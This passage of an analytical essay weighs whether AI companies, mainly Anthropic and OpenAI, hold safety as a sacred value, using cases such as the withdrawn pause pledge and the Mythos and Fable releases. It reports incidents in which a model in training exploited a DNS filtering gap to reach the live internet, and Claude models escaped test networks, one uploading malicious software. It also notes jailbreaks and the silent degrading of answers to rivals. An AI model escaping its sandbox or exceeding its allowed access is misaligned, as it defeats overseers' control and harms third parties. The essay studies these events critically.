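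They consider three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which would have put it behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they value honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not follow. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

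Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have promised a pause of limited length, such as two months, whenever safeguards were missing. Such a promise would have been practical enough to keep, and the company could have used the time to warn governments, though the pause would not have made a dangerous model safe. By November 2026 Anthropic was using limits of this kind, including a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that would burden the company little, such as a minimum number of staff working toward the roadmap's goals, or board approval before the company releases any model above a certain level of capability.

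### After the promise was gone

If fear of a pause had been distorting Anthropic's risk assessments, the company should have found it easier to report bad news after February 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes one such report, an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus filed on November 10, in which the company said it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in existing ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

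As Karnofsky understood the old policy, a similar finding would have required a pause or slowdown unless Anthropic used the escape clause. Under the new policy, the finding mainly commits the company to security research, closer monitoring and an outside review. The announcement is therefore some evidence for his view that people report danger more readily when doing so does not stop their work. But a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be frank whatever its safety policy required.

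An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. One week before the date of those models, Anthropic had changed its definition of the main threshold. Under the new wording, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other things were slowing it down enough to keep overall progress merely steady. The company explained that it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. The change may have been sensible, but it also made the threshold harder to reach. No pause depended on the threshold by then, so some of the temptation to set it high seems to have remained after the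 promise to pause was gone.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of the roadmap's goals on October 6, almost three months before the target date. The goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's reward program for outside testers. This fits Karnofsky's argument that people work best toward goals that are ambitious but achievable. However, Anthropic both chose the goal and decided that it had met it, and meeting one goal is little evidence of what the company will do when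 a goal conflicts with a release.

### Taboo, target or competition

In Karnofsky's account, Anthropic had the same promise when it prepared for ASL-3 and for ASL-4, and people presumably regarded it with similar reverence both times. The ASL-3 preparations were urgent and focused, but during the ASL-4 preparations staff lost direction and felt pushed to play down what their models could do. If treating the promise as sacred had been enough to cause this harm, the ASL-3 preparations should have gone equally badly. The main difference was that people could see how to meet the ASL-3 standard but not the ASL-4 standard, which suggests that unattainable targets caused most of the harm. The comparison is imperfect because missing the ASL-4 standard would also have cost far more money.

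Any threshold with a large penalty attached can put pressure on the people who make the measurements, whether or not anyone treats what they measure as sacred. Staff in the American veterans' health system manipulated appointment records, though they presumably did not regard waiting times as sacred.

Sacred treatment probably better explains why the problem lasted. Karnofsky began arguing for a new policy in February 2025 and needed a year of what he calls effortful work, while in his view the old rules distorted the company's work every day. During that year Anthropic passed two smaller revisions, one of which narrowed its security standard. Anthropic seems to have treated the promise to pause as sacred, but not the details that determined when a pause would be necessary. This was a poor combination, because the company could weaken the rule in small ways while correcting it openly was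 slow and laborious. But the delay could also have come from ordinary caution about a complicated document that the board had to approve.

Competition made a long pause more expensive, and may also have made it pointless if less careful rivals would have taken the lead. It is less clear that competition ruled out every pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% as the market opened when it announced its six-week delay in November. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors who welcome a six-week delay might sell if the delay were two years.

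Researchers could separate these causes better with Anthropic's internal records. If drafts of its risk assessments became more alarming after February 2026 while the models and tests stayed much the same, the threat of a pause had been distorting them. If the drafts began to soften only when staff realized that the company could not meet ASL-4, the unattainable target caused the distortion. Researchers could also study companies that adopted similar thresholds without the same moral language. If their staff felt equal pressure to find models harmless, reverence for the rule contributed little to that pressure. If those companies corrected unworkable rules within weeks, reverence explains much of why Anthropic took a year to correct its own.

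Anthropic's surviving promise to delay when it is in the lead can test the argument about competition. If rivals were the real obstacle, the company should be willing to stop once it is clearly ahead of them. But Anthropic itself has to judge whether it is ahead, and the policy warns that it will often lack enough information about its competitors to tell. A company that did not want to stop could keep concluding that its lead was too small.

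## Decisions at AI companies in which safety met money or power

No model had yet forced Anthropic to choose between its revenue and its promise to pause when it withdrew the promise, so nobody knows what it would have chosen. AI companies have faced similar choices in other cases, and what they did is better evidence than how their leaders talk. A decision to take the safe course best supports the hopeful reading if the company could foresee that it would be expensive and had little to gain from it besides safety.

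### Refusing the Department of War

In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person's decision. On February 26, 2026, a day before the department's deadline, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the bans.

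The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

The contract was small compared with Anthropic's other revenue, but the label could cost the company its sales to every business that works for the military. Officials had threatened this kind of action before the deadline, so the company knew roughly what it was risking.

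Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He said that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without supervision, an objection that a better model could remove. He also said that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. This second objection sounds more like a sacred value, because no improvement in the technology would remove it.

The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and the company avoided a quarrel with employees who had joined because of its principles. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (June 2026), the business analyst Ben Thompson offers a less flattering explanation for the refusal, that Anthropic believes it should have the final say over how anyone uses its models. That could also be true of a company with good principles, since any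 supplier that sets limits on a customer claims some control.

This is still the best evidence that a value protected an AI company's decision from pressure. Anthropic could not have counted on the burst of popularity, and an order from the president could have done it lasting damage. But two days earlier it had dropped its pause commitment, which limited its own training, while it kept its limits on what a customer could do, as we would expect from Vendrov's account.

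### Holding back Mythos and releasing Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release publicly, mainly because of its hacking skill. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Two months later, Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with added guardrails. Amodei has called the delay costly.

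Somebody soon found a way around the guardrails. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and the newest Mythos for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic objected that the method it had seen exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround. According to Thompson, whoever reported the problem apparently worked for Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) writes that the first half of the year exposed the impossible position of the industry's self-appointed safety leader.

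Cynics regard the warnings about Mythos as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very good. Thompson sympathizes but accepts that the cautious release was justified, because he found Fable extremely impressive. A warning can be accurate and also attract customers. A company short of computing power also gives up less by keeping a large model from the public for a while.

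Thompson also asks why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and then fight a government that was restricting it. This would be hard to answer for someone who held safety sacred, but a company that weighs safety heavily against other goods could easily answer that two months of repairs and a set of guardrails might have lowered the risk enough to justify the sale. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many serious flaws the selected organizations fixed in those two months and how many remained when Fable came out.

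### OpenAI's halt in September

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training was practicing searches on a stored copy of the web. It was not supposed to reach the real internet, but it found and used a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web names into addresses, to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

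OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case, the documented argument that the work was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI planned to resume after confirming the repair and attacking its own defenses to look for other gaps. The pause ended on October 1.

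The halt lasted 11 days while OpenAI was competing closely with other companies, and OpenAI decided never to restart the run where the incident happened. ChatGPT and its paid service for other companies continued as normal, so OpenAI lost time more than sales. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later said the decision had set it back competitively and argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

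Other motives are possible. Nine days before the incident, Siddiqui (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was already discussing a slowdown while it was short of computing power. Demand for its Astra model was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Former researchers' warnings and several resignations had also alarmed the public. A pause in training would free chips for paying customers and make the company look responsible.

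The shortage of chips does not explain the halt very well. OpenAI threw away a partly finished training run and must now use that computing power again, which makes little sense if the aim was to save it. Public alarm is a more plausible contributing cause. OpenAI had also slowed some training in August, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed that slowdown to an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. After two escapes in a few months, continuing as usual would have been hard to defend.

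OpenAI's decision resembles a fixed limit more than a sacred value. The safety case depended on a condition, and when that condition failed, the company stopped until it held again. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company had also changed its procedures. OpenAI's most advanced training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

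Anthropic had similar incidents and responded similarly. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs from its cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed three in which Claude models had escaped through badly configured networks and reached real systems. In one of them, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. Two of the affected companies did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended nonessential training, 北京商报 reported.

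Anthropic stresses safety more in public than OpenAI does. If treating safety as sacred made a large difference, the two companies' reactions to an escape would probably have differed more. Their similar reactions suggest that it changes little, at least once an embarrassing incident has become public. However, Anthropic's six-week training delay in November followed no particular incident, and OpenAI has no exact equivalent.

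### The weapons pledge at Google

By some accounts, DeepMind's founders turned down a higher offer to get the ethics board they wanted from Google. The board does not seem to have gained any real power, and Google often makes the important decisions.

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of employees had protested against a project that used Google's software to analyze drone footage for the military, and the company let that contract lapse. In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in developing it.

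The obvious rival explanation is that Google wanted military contracts. In Tetlock's terms, the blog post recast a taboo trade-off between a principle and sales as a tragic one between a principle and the security of democracies. Hassabis and Manyika may have sincerely believed this argument, since Amodei has made much the same one. Either way, Google dropped its original promise after seven years of growing demand from governments. A year later, Anthropic kept its own limit on weapons under much heavier pressure, but that limit was narrower, because Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude for many other purposes.

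### Why sincere belief might excuse more than hypocrisy

Thompson thinks people at Anthropic sincerely believe that they alone take the danger of AI seriously, and that this belief lets them justify whatever suits the business. Critics who think AI companies only pretend to care about safety see a different problem, and they expect employees to eventually notice the pretense and object.

Thompson begins with money. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that cheaper competitors soon imitate. To earn a lasting profit, they need to deal directly with users and replace the software those users now rely on, and they need usage records to train better models. By one estimate he cites, a $200 Claude subscription buys about $8,000 worth of use, and he thinks the companies offer such bargains partly to get the data. A company in this position also has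 good reason not to help its rivals.

Anthropic can cite safety as a respectable reason for each of these steps. It can restrict access to prevent misuse, keep data to catch attackers, and refuse to help competitors because they might be careless. Thompson writes that the justifications work because, to Anthropic, "they aren't justifications". He contrasts this with OpenAI, where people who wanted a research laboratory fought with people who wanted a consumer business until many of them left. He compares Anthropic most closely to Apple, which has always said that decisions serving its own interests protected its users, and was often right.

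This differs from an ordinary excuse because nobody has to lie. An engineer who would never accept money to skip a safety test may support a profitable policy without noticing that it is profitable, so she never experiences a taboo trade-off. The argument resembles moral licensing but doesn't depend on the disputed experiments about it, because Thompson thinks Anthropic's staff see the policy itself as good, not as a lapse that their good record permits.

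Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, gives an insider's version. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, he writes, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety. This reasoning also gives employees a reason to think badly of rivals, because their own racing is harder to defend if OpenAI is also responsible. Zarkesh says he did not fully recognize this reasoning in himself until he left. People who quit may also look for reasons to feel they were right to leave, but he gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, which makes his account more believable.

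### Two policies that came with Fable

Thompson's main examples are two policies that Anthropic announced when it released Fable. One made the model less useful to people building rival models. If a user asked for help with the systems that train a large language model, for example, Anthropic would weaken the answer by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Users could not tell when this happened, although they could tell when Fable blocked requests about hacking or biology. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than one organization in a thousand.

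Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It admitted that it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the new measure would enforce that ban on the people most willing to break it.

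The reason is coherent, but it exempts Anthropic, which uses its own models to speed up its research. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a customer who received a poor answer might have spent days looking for a mistake in her own work. As Thompson notes, the policy also showed that Anthropic was able and willing to change its models silently for its own purposes, which was close to what its critics had feared when the government called it a supply chain risk.

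Anthropic ended the secrecy within days. Fable would instead pass such requests to an older model and tell the user. This counts partly against Thompson, because a company whose beliefs excused everything would presumably have ignored the complaints. But giving up the deception required little sacrifice, because Anthropic still withheld its best model's help from rivals and so kept its commercial advantage.

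Under the other policy, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customers' data for 30 days, including data from business customers whose contracts had meant it kept none. It said it needed the records to prevent jailbreaks and would not train models on them. Thompson replied that the company had offered no safeguard, such as leaving the data with a third party, to stop it from changing its mind. He suspected it would start training on the data once it was sure customers would not leave.

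Anthropic later restored the option of keeping no data. Zarkesh lists this among the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure, which would make it a clear case of safety losing. That reading holds if Anthropic still needed the records to catch dangerous misuse, because it then accepted more danger to keep its customers. But Anthropic may have overstated the need in June, or it may have since found another way to detect attacks.

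This example fits Thompson's argument less well than he expected. He thought the policy would suit Anthropic's business, but it put off the corporate customers who pay the company most, and Anthropic dropped it. A simpler theory, that Anthropic prioritizes safety until customers threaten to leave, explains both the policy and its reversal.

Thompson's argument may also be hard to test. He interprets profitable decisions as good for business and the expensive refusal of the Pentagon's terms as a claim to power. If he counts every sacrifice as a bid for control, no decision by Anthropic could show that he is wrong. In *What if Anthropic is Right?*, Siegler (2026) raises another difficulty. Many people now assume that Anthropic's positions are purely self-serving, for instance when it hesitates to endorse AI models that anyone can download and modify. Siegler asks what follows if the company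 is right about the danger. A policy can protect both the public and the company's profits, so showing that it helps profits doesn't show that it fails to protect the public.

### The complaint that Anthropic does too little

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, makes almost the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he argues that the company does not act sensibly given what its leaders say they believe. They admit a sizable chance that AI will destroy humanity, and justify building it by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares is unsure whether that is morally acceptable, but he has no doubt that anyone who accepts such a responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require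 it.

His evidence includes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill everyone. Amodei brought up Jacob Coxon's resignation and said that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In June, Amodei had put the chance of a collapse of civilization at 10% to 25%, which most viewers would probably consider high.

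One evasive answer on television doesn't prove much about a man who has published long essays on the danger. But Anthropic's leaders could speak plainly in interviews without stopping training or letting a rival pass the company. If they avoid even that, competition is a poor excuse.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a harsher criticism. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the company's safety branding with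 its conduct. The Center also charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

*AISN #86* reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers include Nobel laureates, Soares, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also people who want AI built as fast as possible and founders of other AI companies. They cannot all want the same remedy. Someone who wants faster development presumably signed out of fear that Anthropic would become too powerful, and would be unhappy if the company responded by persuading governments to slow everyone down. The list is therefore better evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic than of how dangerous its models are.

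The charge about lobbying rests partly on an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October. The bill would have replaced much state law on AI safety with federal rules, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing no law. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that congressional offices had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so offering a weak one invites a compromise that is weaker still.

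### Amodei's defense

Amodei had answered many of the same charges in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power, the withdrawal of the pause commitment, the draft bill, and a letter telling Congress that Claude's intrusions into other companies' systems came from a configuration error and were not evidence that the model had bad goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

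Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better. He defended the changes to its safety policy as necessary for flexibility, and the spending on computers as ordinary business. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if its own models are among the best. He also gave his own list of decisions from the past year that had helped safety and hurt the company commercially, and said that they far outweighed Calvin's. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. The table lists possible motives.

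| What Anthropic did | Cost to the company | Possible benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI | Political hostility | Rivals must follow the same rules |
| Filtered biology requests strictly | Some harmless customers turned away | Less danger of blame for an attack |
| Delayed the public release of Mythos | Lost sales | Publicity for the model's skill |
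| Refused the Department of War's terms | Federal business | Goodwill among staff and users |
| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Opposition from chipmakers | Slower Chinese rivals |
| Refused to sell to companies based in China | Lost sales | Less chance for rivals to copy its models |
| Made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Less stock for other owners | Goodwill before the share sale |

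Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions had substantial costs and does not think any of them was a scheme. He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, left Anthropic little choice. If so, the company deserves less credit for making a sacrifice than it appears to.

Calvin's list also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". This belief makes the complaints of Thompson and Soares easier to reconcile. If being ahead is a safety measure, revenue buys safety, and giving up revenue looks like giving up safety. People who think this way can sincerely refuse to trade safety for money while approving almost anything that makes money. They can also feel that they are doing all they can, even though someone like Soares would think the company has barely begun.

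The belief could be correct. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, opposes the company's approach but accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 describes the strategy as racing to the most capable AI Anthropic thinks it can control, then using up its lead on safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month by then. A pause as long as November's would outlast the lead, so Anthropic would fall behind unless its rivals paused too. Until it reaches that level of capability, Anthropic can explain each decision to race as preparation for sacrificing its lead later.

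### Why the cases do not settle the question

Fewer than a dozen cases are well documented, and most come from one company in one year. The same few executives made many of the decisions, so Anthropic's seven sacrifices are not independent pieces of evidence. If Amodei strongly dislikes surveillance, or believes that China is the greatest danger, that alone could explain several of the decisions in the table, even if no one at Anthropic holds safety sacred.

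Outsiders also see an unrepresentative sample of these decisions. As an invented example, suppose a company faces 100 conflicts between safety and money and chooses safety in 30. If it announces 90% of those 30 decisions and the public learns about only 10% of the other 70, people will hear of 27 decisions in favor of safety and 7 against. The company will seem to choose safety 79% of the time instead of 30%. Leaks and hostile journalists can distort the sample in the other direction. A company's worst decision may also be one that nobody recognizes as a decision, such as never starting an expensive test.

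Safety also often helps a company's reputation or recruiting. Suppose a company that sincerely puts safety first has a 90% chance of refusing a government's terms, and a company that cares only about its reputation has a 70% chance. An observer who initially thinks the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to only 56% after seeing a refusal. If the reputation-minded company had only a 10% chance of refusing, the observer should raise it to 90%. The most informative sacrifices are therefore those that bring a company no praise, but outsiders rarely hear about them because a company that publicizes a sacrifice usually gets some praise for it.
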